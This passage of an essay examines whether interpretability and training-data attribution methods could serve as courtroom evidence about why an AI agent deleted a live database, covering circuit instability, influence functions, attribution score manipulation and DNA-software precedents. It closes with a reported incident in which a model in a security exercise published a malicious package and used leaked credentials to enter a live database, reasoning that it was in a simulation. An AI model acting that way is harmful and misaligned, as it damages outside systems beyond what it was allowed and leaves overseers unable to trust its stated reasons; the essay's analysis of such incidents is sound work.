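| 10,000 | 2,067 | 0% | 0% |

Random circuits with 1,000 connections touch all 156 of the model's components, so they always yield the same statement. That statement would pass the filing rule perfectly but provide no information about the model. A stable claim must therefore also beat a null comparison.

The flip rate among circuits of equal size rises from 27% to about 45% when circuits with 5,000 or more connections are excluded. Every discovered circuit that large led to the same statement, and these circuits make up over a third of the total.

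Neither 73% nor 27% is a forecast of how often real experts would disagree, because analysts don't pick settings at random. Most would probably use the popular ones, which would bring their results closer together, but experts hired by opposing sides have a reason to prefer settings that help their client. Mahale studied one small model and one task, and had planned to repeat the study on a second model, Pythia-160m, but had not yet done so.

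### Settings that gave no answer

The other 8,279 combinations, 52.3% of the total, produced no claim at all, because no circuit met the required standard. They resemble the "inconclusive" answers of firearms examiners, and the way one counts them matters just as much. The 73.2% leaves them out, as PCAST's error rates do. If we put them back and draw two combinations at random from all 15,840:

- in 6% of pairs, both give a claim and the claims match;
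- in 17%, both give a claim and the claims differ;
- in 50%, only one gives a claim;
- in 27%, neither does.

Most likely, then, one expert will offer an explanation and the other will report that she found none. A jury would hear only from the first expert unless the opposing side called the second.

A rule fixed in advance decided whether each combination gave a claim, so nobody could avoid hard cases, as examiners who know they are being tested can. But the rule didn't respond to the difficulty of the case, since the model and the task never changed. Whether an analyst got an answer depended heavily on how she measured success. Only 13 of 3,960 combinations failed to give a claim when the measure was comprehensiveness, compared with 78% when it was sufficiency. An expert who reports a circuit should say how many other settings she tried and how many of them found nothing.

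### New data, same settings

Analysts can also disagree when they use identical settings on slightly different data. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, tested this on GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B, a Meta model with about a billion parameters. They resampled their test sentences 100 times, so some sentences were repeated and others left out, and searched for a circuit each time. They compared circuits by the Jaccard index, the number of connections two circuits share divided by the number in either.

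The average index was 0.56. Two circuits of 25 connections that share 18 of them would score about the same, because they have 32 distinct connections between them (18/32). The index was higher for newly generated sentences (about 0.79) and reworded prompts (about 0.80). Changing the settings could lower the index much more than changing the data. On one task, changing two settings produced a circuit that shared few connections with the typical one, with an index of 0.086.

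Part of the variation comes from the model itself. When Méloux and colleagues measured each connection's effect exactly, it still varied a lot from one sentence to the next, with a standard deviation often near half the average. The approximations that analysts need for larger models increased the variation. The researchers tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its average index exceeds 0.8 over at least 100 resamplings, a standard that the average circuit in their own experiment would not meet.

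### Different circuits, perhaps the same mechanism

Two experts whose findings overlap little may still agree about how the model works. They may be describing the same mechanism by different parts of it, or they may have found different pathways, since large networks have backups.

Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, looked for circuits in five Pythia models of different sizes. The task was to copy from earlier text, so that after a sequence like "A B C D … A B C", the model should produce D. They extracted 75 circuits, keeping the task fixed and varying only how common the words were. Circuits for rare and common words looked different, with similarity indices as low as 0.37 in the largest model. Someone comparing the diagrams might have concluded that the model handles rare words differently from common ones.

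The researchers then tried each circuit on the other words. Connections that appeared only in one frequency group's circuit improved performance on the other groups 81% to 97% as much as they did on their own group. In the four larger models, the connections that most groups shared recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. When the researchers trained six small models to follow two separate rules, the same procedure found two mechanisms, which shows that the tests could detect a real difference.

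If this result applied to Mahale's circuits, the 73.2% would partly measure differences in description. Mahale argues that it does not, because those circuits also behaved differently. Two of them were both right or both wrong on 60% of sentences, barely more than expected by chance given each one's accuracy.

Differences in circuit accuracy can explain part of the disagreement between the two studies. In Bayat Makou and colleagues' study, circuits from the four larger models kept at least 80% of the full model's accuracy. Mahale's smallest circuits, which had just ten connections and supplied a third of the claims, were right about 51% of the time, close to the rate from guessing between two names. Circuits that are little better than guesses will succeed on different sentences whatever the full model is doing. Low accuracy can't explain all of the disagreement, though, because even the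 largest circuits, which were right about 95% of the time, made their few mistakes on different sentences. A court should worry more when two experts' circuits both reproduce the agent's behaviour but point to different causes than when inaccurate circuits disagree.

Experts can find out which situation they are in by running each circuit on the other's test cases, and they should keep only the connections they selected. Many researchers instead keep every outgoing connection of any component in the circuit, which Bayat Makou and colleagues found can raise the circuit's apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points.

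It may also help to make the claim at a higher level. Hu and colleagues point to studies in which the overall algorithm stayed much the same across training and model sizes while the components carrying it out changed. The claim that "the agent copied the folder's label into its decision" might therefore hold up in a second analysis even if "these nine components did it" did not, and the first claim is closer to what a jury needs. But Mahale's statements were already coarse, and 57% of pairs still differed when the statements named only the early, middle or late layers.

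The amount of variation in commercial models is unknown, but the evidence from other models is discouraging. Méloux and colleagues found more variation in the Llama models than in GPT-2 small. In the Pythia models, repeated searches with equally common words had an average index of 0.79 in the smallest model and 0.39 in the largest.

### Standards that exist so far

*Daubert* asks whether standards control a technique's operation. If results depend this much on settings, shared rules for choosing them would help. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) concludes that the field has grown without widely enforced standards for checking experiments. In its main example, two peer-reviewed papers gave contradictory explanations of how small networks learn a certain kind of mathematical operation. A third paper later found that both were partly right and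 that their methods had made direct comparison impossible.

One proposal is an online platform where researchers would post replications, failed experiments and criticism, and where the community would turn good practice into written guidelines. The proposal includes a short draft of these guidelines. For example, an analyst who swaps activations between a normal and an altered prompt should try several kinds of altered prompt and record how the outcome varies. Someone who claims that a feature represents a concept should check how often the concept appears without the feature.

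There are reasonable objections to writing standards now. Researchers don't yet agree on what a good experiment looks like, methods change quickly, and a premature checklist could discourage better ideas or make weak studies look rigorous. Lan and colleagues reply that guidelines can be minimal and easy to revise, and that biologists benefited from agreeing on what to report about gene-activity experiments. They also say that nobody should trust an auditing system until people have tried and refined it.

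That caution suits science better than litigation, because an expert who testifies next year can't wait for the guidelines to mature. If they change every month, she will have to show which version she followed and that she chose it before seeing her result.

Several groups have proposed rules that the expert could adopt meanwhile. Mahale offers the filing rule, Méloux and colleagues the 0.8 threshold, and Barez and colleagues a framework that evaluates interpretability claims on five dimensions. Following one of these would be better than following none, but a judge would notice that the expert had picked her own standard. In the STRmix case, the police laboratory had followed guidelines from a national association of laboratories, but no comparable body issues guidelines for interpretability.

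### Peer review and checks from outside

Some interpretability research passes ordinary peer review. The studies by Méloux and colleagues and Lan and colleagues, for example, appeared at major conferences. Much other work is posted directly online. The survey by Barez and colleagues uses different colours to distinguish representative works that were formally published from those that were not. According to Lan and colleagues, a good deal of useful criticism is in forum posts, social-media threads, chat servers and private messages, where outsiders struggle to find it. A lawyer preparing a cross-examination would have the same difficulty.

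Peer review is a weak check because reviewers rarely repeat the experiments. The two contradictory papers on small networks both passed it. Replication by people who didn't build the tool is a stronger check.

Outsiders could test natural language autoencoders because Anthropic had released versions for open models. But Anthropic does not release Claude's weights, so outsiders can't repeat the experiments on Claude Opus 4.6 without the company's help. More generally, the people best placed to validate a tool on a commercial model are employees of the company that may become the defendant.

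### Who has to accept the method

Whether a tool is generally accepted depends on who counts as the relevant scientific community. If only the people who build and use the tool count, nearly every tool is generally accepted, as firearms analysis was among firearms examiners. A wider community would include statisticians, other machine-learning researchers and perhaps neuroscientists, who have debated for decades what one can infer from brain recordings. The wider community seems right for claims such as "this activity caused that behaviour", because the main difficulties concern inference and measurement.

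Interpretability researchers disagree about what their field is for. Barez and colleagues describe six orientations. Ambitious researchers aim for a complete account of how a model works. Pragmatic researchers look for tools that help with particular safety tasks and judge them by whether they help. Others study how mechanisms form during training, trace behaviour to its causes over time, ask models to interpret themselves, or automate the search. A pragmatic researcher can be content with a probe that catches most lies, even if she can't say what it detects. An expert asked why a particular agent deleted a database may need the fuller explanation that ambitious researchers want but don't yet have.

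Researchers also disagree about what causes the instability. Some attribute it to non-identifiability, which more data would not fix. Méloux and colleagues say their results are consistent with this view but don't prove it, because better estimates and more data might remove some of the variation. Bayat Makou and colleagues think the search software picks from a set of interchangeable circuits, which would make much of the variation harmless. Hu and colleagues think the underlying problem is that the field lacks a general logic for inferring mechanisms from observations.

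Researchers agree more on the basics. Few would now defend a causal claim that rests on a probe alone, and most would want an intervention and a comparison with a null model. A judge could fairly find that researchers generally accept probing as a way to detect information and intervention as a way to test its effects, but do not generally accept a particular account of what an agent "believed". Whether the technique counts as generally accepted may well depend on how broadly the judge describes it.

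### How courts treated DNA software

Many of these questions first arose with programs that interpret DNA mixtures. Their makers ran much of the testing, kept the code secret, and sold results that jurors could not check by eye.

The trial judge in the STRmix case held a full hearing and appointed two experts. Both thought the software reliable in general, but one thought it unreliable in the way the laboratory had used it. The defendant's supposed share of the DNA amounted to eight or nine cells. According to Duke Law (2020), the judge excluded the result mainly because the police laboratory had not properly validated the software for samples that complex.

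In *United States v. Gissantaner* (2021), the Sixth Circuit took a more generous view of nearly every factor. It held that a technique meets the testing factor if someone can test it, and that disputes over whether the testing was adequate usually belong in cross-examination. Peer review did not require independent authors, because anonymous reviewers supply some independence. Acceptance had to be general but did not have to be uniform. More than 45 of the country's roughly 200 forensic laboratories used STRmix at the time.

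Another appeals court, the Third Circuit, went further in March 2026. In *United States v. Anderson*, it refused the defence's request for the source code of TrueAllele, a DNA-comparison program, and remarked that "*Daubert* is not a criminal discovery device." Cybergenetics had used its program to compare the defendant's DNA with a mixture on a gun, after the state police laboratory could not say whether they matched. The program reported a likelihood ratio of 11.5 trillion.

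They reasoned that the defence could test the program without reading its code, because it had the underlying algorithm, a log of changes to the code, the use of a computer running TrueAllele, and about 27,000 other DNA profiles to test it on. Cybergenetics had also run the same data through five programs made by others, and all gave similar ratios. Mahale did not find this kind of agreement between methods among circuits.

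The evidence on error rates was less independent. The government's expert, the founder of Cybergenetics, cited a false positive rate of 0.005% from a study he did with a state laboratory. For a ratio as high as the defendant's, he estimated one error in 146 trillion. No one could have measured that rate by counting errors, because by the 3/*n* rule it would take over 400 trillion comparisons without an error to support it. The court accepted both figures as evidence of reliability.

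Cybergenetics was commonly involved in validating its own software, TrueAllele. *Adversarial Scrutiny of Evidentiary Statistical Software* (Abebe, Hardt and colleagues, 2022) examined eight validation studies of TrueAllele. The company's founder co-wrote seven of them, and the eighth thanked him for his guidance. In a draft review of DNA mixture methods, the federal standards agency NIST (2021) concluded that too little data was public for outsiders to assess how reliable the methods were, including the software, according to ISHI News' *NIST Publishes Review of DNA Mixture Interpretation Methods*. NIST revised the review after public comment.

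Courts have mostly let the developers keep their code secret. DeVito and Jurs, in *Scientific Models and Computer Tiers* (2025), found only one decision that ordered disclosure, *State v. Pickett* in New Jersey, which required strict confidentiality. New York's highest court admitted TrueAllele without disclosure in *People v. Wakefield* (2022), even under the *Frye* test.

These rulings could help an interpretability expert, because judges who followed them could count a developer's own studies and peer-reviewed papers by the people who built the tool. The help would be limited, though, because DNA software has dozens of validation studies and no interpretability method has nearly that many.

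The reasoning on secrecy in *Anderson* may also help her opponent. The Third Circuit refused the defence access to the code because the defence could run the program on cases it chose. Nobody can test a probe that way without running the underlying model and recording its activations. If the developer offers evidence from a probe but won't let the other side run the model, the main reason for tolerating secrecy does not apply.

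### Letting the other side choose the tests

DeVito and Jurs propose that courts exclude expert evidence from inherently opaque systems, including many neural networks. This would probably exclude evidence from natural language autoencoders, which consist of two large neural networks, but not evidence from simple probes. The agent is also opaque, but it is the subject of the testimony rather than its source. The proposal seems too strict, because black-box studies can measure how often an opaque method is wrong.

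Abebe and colleagues point out that reading a statistical tool's source code can expose programming mistakes but reveals little about how often the tool gives wrong answers. Ordinary validation studies are limited because their designers choose the test cases. A tool could be right on 99% of samples and always wrong on the other 1%, and its high average accuracy would not help a defendant whose sample fell in that 1%.

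Their remedy is to let the defence choose. It picks a family of test sets, *F*, each resembling the disputed case in some respect, and a standard of performance. The tool passes only if it meets the standard on every set *Q* in the family:

check(tool, Q) = Pass for every Q in F.

For a DNA mixture, one set might contain only samples with a similar amount of DNA, and another only samples with the same number of contributors. In the database case, where the company's expert offers the probe, the developer would choose the sets. It might ask for one set of transcripts as long as the one in the incident, one in which the folder's name is misleading, and one in which the agent has been told to free disk space. The probe would have to work on each set, even if it did well on average.

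Each added set requires more test cases. If the developer demands a false positive rate below 5%, the company needs at least 59 clean cases per set, or 177 for three sets, with no false alarms. Abebe and colleagues accept that too many sets, or overly specific ones, would make it impossible to use any statistical software as evidence, and they rule out tests built around a single known failure. The judge would have to decide which requests resemble the incident closely enough to be fair.

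They designed the scheme for criminal defendants, who often can't afford experts. Companies in a dispute over a deleted database usually can afford them, and AI transcripts cost much less to produce than DNA mixtures. Adversarial testing may therefore be easier to carry out for interpretability evidence than for the software that inspired the scheme, provided the developer gives both sides access to the model.

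## Tracing a failure to training data

The company suing over its deleted database could also blame the developer's choice of training data. Suppose its expert searches that data and produces a ranked list of documents. The top document is a blog post in which an engineer deletes every folder called "test" without looking inside. She wants to tell the jury that the post taught the agent to do the same. She made her list using training-data attribution, which has a clearer definition of a right answer than most interpretability methods, but checking an answer can take an enormous amount of computation.

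### What attribution tries to estimate

Attribution methods estimate how a model would behave if its developer had left certain examples out of training. Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, give the usual definition of one example's influence, which in plain notation is

influence(z) = m(D) − m(D without z).

Here *D* is the training data, *z* is the example, and *m* is a measurement of the trained model, such as how often it deletes live databases. If the agent deletes the database in 80% of re-runs, and would have done so in 50% if trained without the blog post, the blog post's influence is 30 percentage points.

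The blog post might describe exactly what the agent did and still have made no difference, if the agent would have learned the same habit from many other documents. A search for similar text can show that the developer trained on such material, but not that it influenced the agent.

The direct way to find a document's influence on a model is to retrain the model without it. Doing this for every document would take a separate training run each time, so researchers have looked for shortcuts.

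### Influence functions

The best-known shortcut comes from statistics. It calculates what would happen if one example counted very slightly more in training, then scales the result to estimate the effect of removing it. Zhu and Cangelosi (2025), in *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions*, give the formula as

I(z, z_test) = −∇L(z_test, θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ).

- *z* is the training example, and *z_test* is the output to be explained.
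- θ stands for the model's parameters at the end of training.
- *L* is the loss, which is lower when the model gives the text a higher probability.
- ∇*L* is the gradient, a list of how much the loss would change if each parameter increased slightly. The ᵀ lays the first list on its side so that the multiplication gives a single number.
- *H* is the Hessian, a table describing how the average training loss curves around θ. Its inverse, *H*⁻¹, converts the pull of one example into the distance the parameters would move.

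A negative result means that giving *z* more weight would make the output more likely, so the expert would look for documents with large negative values. Removing one of *n* examples is roughly the same as reducing its weight by 1/*n*, so the predicted change in loss is −I/*n*.

The approximation can be close in a very simple model. The average of 100 numbers is the single value with the smallest total squared distance from them, so it counts as a trained model with one parameter. If the average is 50 and one of the numbers is 150, the influence function predicts that removing that number would lower the average by 1, and the actual drop is 1.01.

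The derivation assumes that the loss has a single lowest point and that training has reached it. Neither is true of a language model, so *H* may have no usable inverse. Researchers therefore replace *H* with a better-behaved approximation and add a small constant, called damping, so that the inverse exists. They also need approximations because *H* has a billion times a billion entries for a model with a billion parameters.

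### Retraining and replaying

Retraining-based methods don't use the formula. Researchers train many models on random subsets of the data, then fit an equation that predicts a model's behaviour from the examples it was trained on. *Efficiently Verifiable Proofs of Data Attribution* (Karchmer, Pawelczyk and Neel, 2025) reports that this can be more accurate than influence functions where both are feasible. It also reports that researchers in one study trained three million small image classifiers to apply the method.

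Training changes a model's parameters in many small steps, each based on a batch of examples. Trajectory-based methods calculate how a small change at one step would have carried through to the end of the original run, and they need the developer's record of that run. *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* (Deng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) analyses a version that estimates the effect of dropping an example from a single step, which is narrower than the definition above. If the blog post was used in five steps, the expert has to account for all five.

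The most accurate of these methods calculates the influence function exactly by working backwards through the whole training run. Ilyas and Engstrom (2025) found in *MAGIC* that this takes three to five times as much computation as training the model, and it has to be repeated for each output someone wants explained.

### The linear datamodeling score

Researchers usually report a method's accuracy as its linear datamodeling score (LDS). To calculate it, they

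1. choose random subsets of the training data, each leaving out, say, 1% of the examples;
2. train a model on each subset and measure its behaviour;
3. predict that behaviour for each subset by adding up the attribution scores of the examples in it;
4. calculate the rank correlation between the predictions and the measurements.

A rank correlation of 1 means the predictions put the subsets in exactly the right order, and 0 means the order is no better than random. Suppose the database expert tests her method with five groups of documents.

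| Group left out | Predicted fall in deletion rate | Actual fall |
|---|---|---|
| A | 40 points | 3 points |
| B | 30 points | 4 points |
| C | 20 points | 2 points |
| D | 10 points | 1 point |
| E | 0 points | 0 points |

The two orders differ only in that A and B have changed places. If *d* is the difference between a group's two ranks and *n* is the number of groups, the rank correlation is

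ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)) = 1 − (6 × 2) / (5 × 24) = 0.9.

This score is excellent, but the predictions are about ten times too large. A jury would hear that without group A the deletion rate would have fallen from 80% to 40%, when it would have fallen only to 77%. Heidari, Arefin and colleagues (2026) point out in *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* that a rank correlation cannot reveal such errors, because it stays the same when all the predictions are multiplied by the same positive number.

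They also show what goes wrong when documents can replace each other. In their example, a model succeeds at a task only if its training includes group 1 or 2, and also group 3 or 4. By symmetry, each group gets a quarter of the credit, so every pair of groups has the same total score. But four of the six pairs are enough for success and two are not, so the scores divide the credit correctly but can't be used to predict which pairs work. Leaving out any single group changes nothing, so a one-at-a-time analysis would find no effect from any of the four. The same can happen with backup routes inside a model.

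### What recent scores mean

The rank correlations in recent work range from almost perfect to almost zero. The last column of this table converts each one into the share of pairs that the method would put in the right order, assuming that predictions and results are both normally distributed. Random guessing would put 50% of pairs in the right order.

| Method and model | Rank correlation | Pairs in the right order |
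|---|---|---|
| MAGIC, fine-tuning Gemma-2B, random 1% left out | 0.97 | 93% |
| AdamW-influence, GPT-2 | 0.73 to 0.84 | 77% to 83% |
| AdamW-influence, Llama 3.2-1B | 0.28 to 0.67 | 59% to 74% |
| Traceprop, small model trained from scratch | 0.64 | 73% |
| Traceprop, fine-tuning Pythia-160M | 0.07 | 52% |

Ilyas and Engstrom's result is a large improvement over older methods, which they found did no better than chance on Gemma-2B. Their predictions were also about the right size, while the older methods got the order of magnitude wrong. The AdamW-influence figures from Deng and colleagues compare predictions with the effects of dropping single examples from single training steps, so they are not LDS values.

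The lowest score may not reflect a flaw in the method. Nautiyal (2026), in *Traceprop*, estimated that random variation between training runs would have limited even a good method to about 0.17 on Pythia-160M, with a wide margin of error. His explanation is that a model that has already learned a great deal barely depends on any one fine-tuning example. If so, it can be correct to conclude that no single document was responsible, and a failed search for a training cause, like the one in the Claude Mythos 5 incident of 2026, doesn't necessarily mean the investigators searched badly.

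### Why a rank correlation is not a false positive rate

The expert claims that this document caused this output. The false positive rate for that claim is how often her method would identify a document as the cause when it made no difference. A linear datamodeling score (LDS) does not measure this rate. To measure it, testers would need to run the method on many documents that made no difference and count how many it identified as causes.

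The LDS may not test the blog post's score at all. If each of 100 subsets leaves out a random 1% of the data, the post will be missing from one subset on average, and there is a 37% chance that it will be missing from none. If the training set is large, any subset that leaves out the post also leaves out thousands of other documents, so an error in the post's score will hardly affect the total. The LDS can therefore be 0.97 even if the post's score is badly wrong.

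*Which Rollout Taught It That?* (Nautiyal, 2026) tested attribution methods on a behaviour with a known cause. Nautiyal trained Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small language model, to answer the nonsense word "frobnitz" with "QZXBT". The training used ten examples and then reinforcement learning, in which the model produces trial responses and training favours those that earn a reward. For a limited period, some responses containing "QZXBT" earned a bonus, and the attribution methods had to identify those responses as the cause.

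He had checked the cause in an earlier, closely matched experiment. Retraining without the boosted responses made the habit 15 to 35 percentage points less common, while retraining without the same number of random responses did not change it.

The boosted responses made up about 9% of the total. When the main methods flagged that same number of responses, about 40% of those flagged had been boosted. This is over four times better than chance, with a false positive rate of only about 6%. The other 60% were flagged wrongly, because there were far more unboosted responses than boosted ones. In a real training set, where perhaps one document in a million is responsible for a failure, a 6% false positive rate would mean about 60,000 documents flagged wrongly for every one flagged correctly.

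Even the 40% overstates what the methods found. Nautiyal ranked the training steps by the size of their gradients, without considering "QZXBT", and matched or beat the best method in two of three training runs. Only steps where responses earned different rewards could change the model, and the bonus created such differences. So the methods mostly detected when the model was learning, not which responses caused the habit. Among the steps where the bonus applied, every method was close to chance.

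He also tested whether the methods could pick out individual responses. After he controlled for each response's fluency, one method had AUROCs of 0.49, 0.62 and 0.63 in the three training runs. When he generated new responses from the model that had given 0.62, the figure fell to 0.53. An expert who ran the analysis once could have reported either number in good faith. The gradients of the trigger word itself did point in the expected direction in all three runs, so methods that trace particular words may do better. All of these results come from one planted habit in one small model.

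### Testing at full scale

Attribution does well on testability because retraining gives a definite answer, but retraining is expensive. *Enhancing Training Data Attribution with Representational Optimization* (2025) describes calculating a linear datamodeling score (LDS) by training Qwen2.5-0.5B, which has half a billion parameters, on 100 subsets of each dataset. In *Traceprop*, Nautiyal could manage hundreds of retrainings only for a tiny model, and did not attempt them for models with 1 billion or 6.9 billion parameters. For a frontier model, a hundred full retrainings would cost about a hundred times as much as building the model itself.

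Later stages of training use far less data, and an expert could repeat them from a saved copy of the model. This makes it much easier to test a claim that the developer's fine-tuning data caused the deletion than a claim that one blog post among billions of web pages did.

The success on Gemma-2B also came from fine-tuning. Ilyas and Engstrom warn that their method needs a training process in which small changes to the data have smoothly varying effects, and many standard processes don't meet this condition. They often avoid the problem by starting the analysis a few hundred steps into training, but then the method can't account for data that the model saw earlier. The method's accuracy also fell as they left out larger shares of the data.

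### Two models from the same data

Training twice on identical data usually produces two different models, because each run starts from random parameters and takes the examples in random order. Mlodozeniec and colleagues therefore describe training as a random draw from a range of possible models, where the data determine how likely each model is.

Suppose that 80 of 100 models trained with the blog post delete live databases, compared with 60 of 100 trained without it. The expert can then claim that the blog post made deletion more common. If the post never prevented a deletion, it made the difference in 20 of the 80 models that delete, but the expert can't tell from these figures whether the agent in the lawsuit is one of the 20.

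Averages can also hide an effect. In one example, removing one data point barely changed the average prediction but made predictions vary much more between models. A training document with that effect could matter in a case about a rare failure, and a method that measures only averages would miss it.

Randomness also affects how to read the evidence against influence functions. Earlier researchers found that the estimates often failed to match the result of retraining without a single example. Mlodozeniec and colleagues answer that leave-one-out is "not broken, just noisy". Suppose the deletion rate varies between training runs with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, and the blog post changes the average by 1 point. An expert would need about 800 runs with the blog post and 800 without it for the expected difference to be twice its standard error. Mlodozeniec and colleagues also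 show that influence functions can approximate the change in the range of models without assuming that the loss has a single lowest point. However, their proofs need other conditions, and their experiments used small networks. This is a good defence of the theory, but it doesn't help an expert whose case depends on one document with a tiny effect.

Ilyas and Engstrom instead fix the starting parameters and the order of the data, so that the same data always produce the same model, and ask how that model would have changed if the data had been different. This is closer to the single-failure question in *Kumho Tire*. It works only if the developer recorded every random choice and can repeat the run on its hardware. Otherwise the expert can only make claims about the range of models the data could have produced.

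### Where trajectory-based methods go wrong

Deng and colleagues trace some of these methods' errors to a formula that does not match how the developer trained the model. Existing formulas assume a simple training procedure called stochastic gradient descent, but developers now mostly use a more complicated one called AdamW. Correcting the formula raised the rank correlation from 0.48 to 0.84 in the best case for GPT-2, and from 0.02 to only 0.09 in the worst case for a small image classifier. An opposing lawyer should therefore ask whether the expert's formula matches the training procedure in the developer's records.

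Other errors come from assuming that each change has a linear effect. These errors increase with the learning rate, which controls the size of each training step, and accumulate over later steps. Estimates are therefore worst for examples the model saw early in a long training run, which would include much of its web text. Small differences in how chips do arithmetic add a little more error that no attribution method can remove.

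The same researchers derived a formula that estimates the error for each example without retraining. In their tests, its rank correlation with the true size of the error was between 0.83 and 0.89. If the correlation holds for larger models, an expert could give the court a reliability estimate for the document in dispute rather than an average for the method.

### Peer review, standards and acceptance

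Statisticians have used influence functions since the 1970s, and major conferences have published the main adaptations to neural networks, so peer review is probably the easiest Daubert factor to satisfy. The standards factor is harder to satisfy because the results depend heavily on which method the expert picks.

Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, compared 12 methods on five tasks and seven fine-tuned models. The methods relied on gradients, the model's internal states, similarity as measured by a separate model, or shared words alone. Methods of the same type agreed moderately about which documents mattered, but those of different types agreed little, and how much depended on the task. As with circuits, two experts could therefore give a jury quite different accounts of the same output.

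A judge could reasonably find that researchers accept retraining as the standard for checking an attribution. Researchers agree much less on any method for estimating the result without retraining.

### Scores that someone wants to change

Attribution scores can determine who gets paid for data, which gives people a reason to manipulate the scores. Gao, Hui and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of Data Attribution When Learning Is Distributed*, studied federated learning, in which several organisations, such as hospitals, train a shared model without pooling their data. One participant added a small batch of artificial examples to its data, choosing categories that its real data lacked and adjusting the examples so that its contributions resembled the model's normal progress. Its attribution score rose, and most other participants' scores fell. The model stayed as accurate as before,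 and defences designed to detect unusual contributions missed the manipulation.

A data supplier facing a lawsuit would want a lower score, and Gao and colleagues did not test whether scores can be deliberately lowered. But their result shows that a normal-looking training run does not guarantee that scores are free of manipulation.

The party that calculates the scores can also alter them. Karchmer and colleagues give the example of a developer that pays suppliers in proportion to their scores and saves money by halving every score. An LDS would not reveal this, because halving all the scores leaves their order unchanged.

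### Working without full access

Outside experts often lack access to the model or its training data, or lack the computing power. In *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints*, Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2025) tested what an outsider can do with a substitute model trained on the same data. A substitute with the same general design as the original gave similar attribution scores even when its size differed, but one with a different design did not, even when the researchers had trained it to imitate the original's answers.

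They also found that untrained models gave informative scores. They present this as a way to save money, and it may be one. In court, it is also a reason to run the method on a null model, to check whether the blog post scores just as highly there.

All of these approaches require the training data. Without it, an outsider can at most try to infer whether a particular document was in the training set. That is a different question, and it comes up more often in copyright disputes.

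Developers could make later investigations take much less work by keeping records as they train. Nautiyal's *Traceprop* software saves a compressed gradient for every example during fine-tuning. This lengthened training by 2.6% for a model with 1 billion parameters and 11.3% for one with 6.9 billion. Records made before an incident would also be harder to tailor to a lawsuit.

### Proofs that an outsider can check

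Suppose the developer has done the compute-intensive calculation and reports that the blog post had almost no influence. Karchmer and colleagues explain why the company can't verify this just by training a few models on random subsets of the data and checking how well the developer's scores predict their behaviour. If the average squared error is 0.22, the company can't tell whether that is the lowest error possible or whether honestly computed scores would have achieved 0.022.

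Their solution is a protocol between a "prover" with plenty of computing power and a "verifier" with little. The verifier estimates how accurate the best possible scores would be, without finding them, and compares this with the accuracy of the scores it received. To save work, it hands some of the retraining to the prover and spot-checks the results. If both follow the protocol, the verifier gets scores whose average squared error is within a chosen tolerance, ε, of the best possible. If the prover cheats, the verifier very probably either detects it or gets good scores anyway. The number of models the verifier must train grows in proportion to 1/ε² and does not depend on the size of the training set.

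This protocol could let a court-appointed expert check a developer's attribution without repeating all of it. But the verifier still has to train full models, and the guarantee limits the combined error across all the scores rather than the error in each one. If each example has an even chance of being in a subset, ε limits the sum of the squared errors in the individual scores, so a single score could be wrong by as much as √ε. With ε at 0.01, the developer could misstate the blog post's score by 0.1. Reducing that to 0.01 would require an ε of 0.0001 and about 10,000 times as many retrainings. The protocol also checks only additive scores, so it would not reveal documents that can substitute for each other.

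### Groups of documents, and leads

Attribution is easier to defend when the claim is about many documents, because the effect of a large group can be distinguished from the randomness of training even when the effect of one document cannot. Removing all the boosted responses clearly weakened the "QZXBT" habit, although no method could reliably identify them individually. MAGIC's near-perfect scores were also for groups. *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026) reports strong agreement with models retrained from scratch for a method that can score sets of examples of any size.

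This may be enough for a lawsuit. Without having to identify the script that caused the damage, the company could argue that the developer trained the agent on a large collection of careless administration scripts.

Naming the right source can still be difficult. In *Traceprop*, Nautiyal tested whether group scores could identify the responsible source in four sets of financial and criminal-justice records. The scores were more accurate than a simpler method on three of the four sets, but identified the wrong source at least a third of the time. Tailor, Felicioni and Ciosek (2026) write in *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* that most methods score a group by adding up its members' scores, which gives near-duplicates too much credit. They instead score the group as a whole by how much less certain the model would be without it.

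Attribution can also identify documents to test in a retraining experiment. The database expert could take the 1,000 documents that her method ranks highest in the fine-tuning data and repeat the fine-tuning five times without them. For comparison, she would repeat it five more times, each time leaving out a new random set of 1,000 documents. If every agent in the first group deleted live databases less often than every agent in the second, the probability of that happening by chance would be 1 in 252. Her evidence would then come from the ten retrained agents and would not depend on the reliability of the original ranking.

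## The Claude Mythos 5 incident as a worked case

In 2026 a real agent behaved much as the one in the database case is alleged to have done, attacking live systems that its written reasoning described as part of a test. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company had given Claude Mythos 5 a capture-the-flag exercise, in which a model must break into a fictional company's computers and retrieve hidden data. Anthropic told the model in the prompt that it had no internet access, but it did, because of a configuration error in a test environment built with an outside partner. The model published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository where programmers get most Python software. Fifteen outside systems ran the package before PyPI removed it less than an hour later. Anthropic believes that all fifteen belonged to security companies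 that scan new packages. One of these companies leaked its credentials, and the model used them to enter the company's live database.

The transcript records the model's actions, but the reason for them is much less clear. The model may have mistaken the real internet for part of the exercise, or it may have had enough evidence to recognize that it was real and continued anyway.

### Two accounts in six weeks

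Anthropic first explained the incident on 30 July, writing in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that Claude "believed" the package registry was part of the simulation. It called such beliefs arguably reasonable, and judged this incident and two others to be closer to operational failures than alignment failures. As evidence, it cited the model's written reasoning, which regularly called the internet a simulation. But Anthropic also quoted a passage from early in the run in which the model wrote that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay". The model then concluded again that it was in a simulation, partly because the systems' clocks showed the year as 2026, which was correct.

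Anthropic withdrew the claim on 9 September. It wrote that it should have avoided such strong claims about Claude's beliefs "based solely on what Claude said it believed", and that its wish to disclose the incidents quickly had limited the first analysis. It now saw two faults in the models. One was biased reasoning, or reading evidence selectively to justify one's actions. The other was recklessness, or continuing a task even when this could cause harm.

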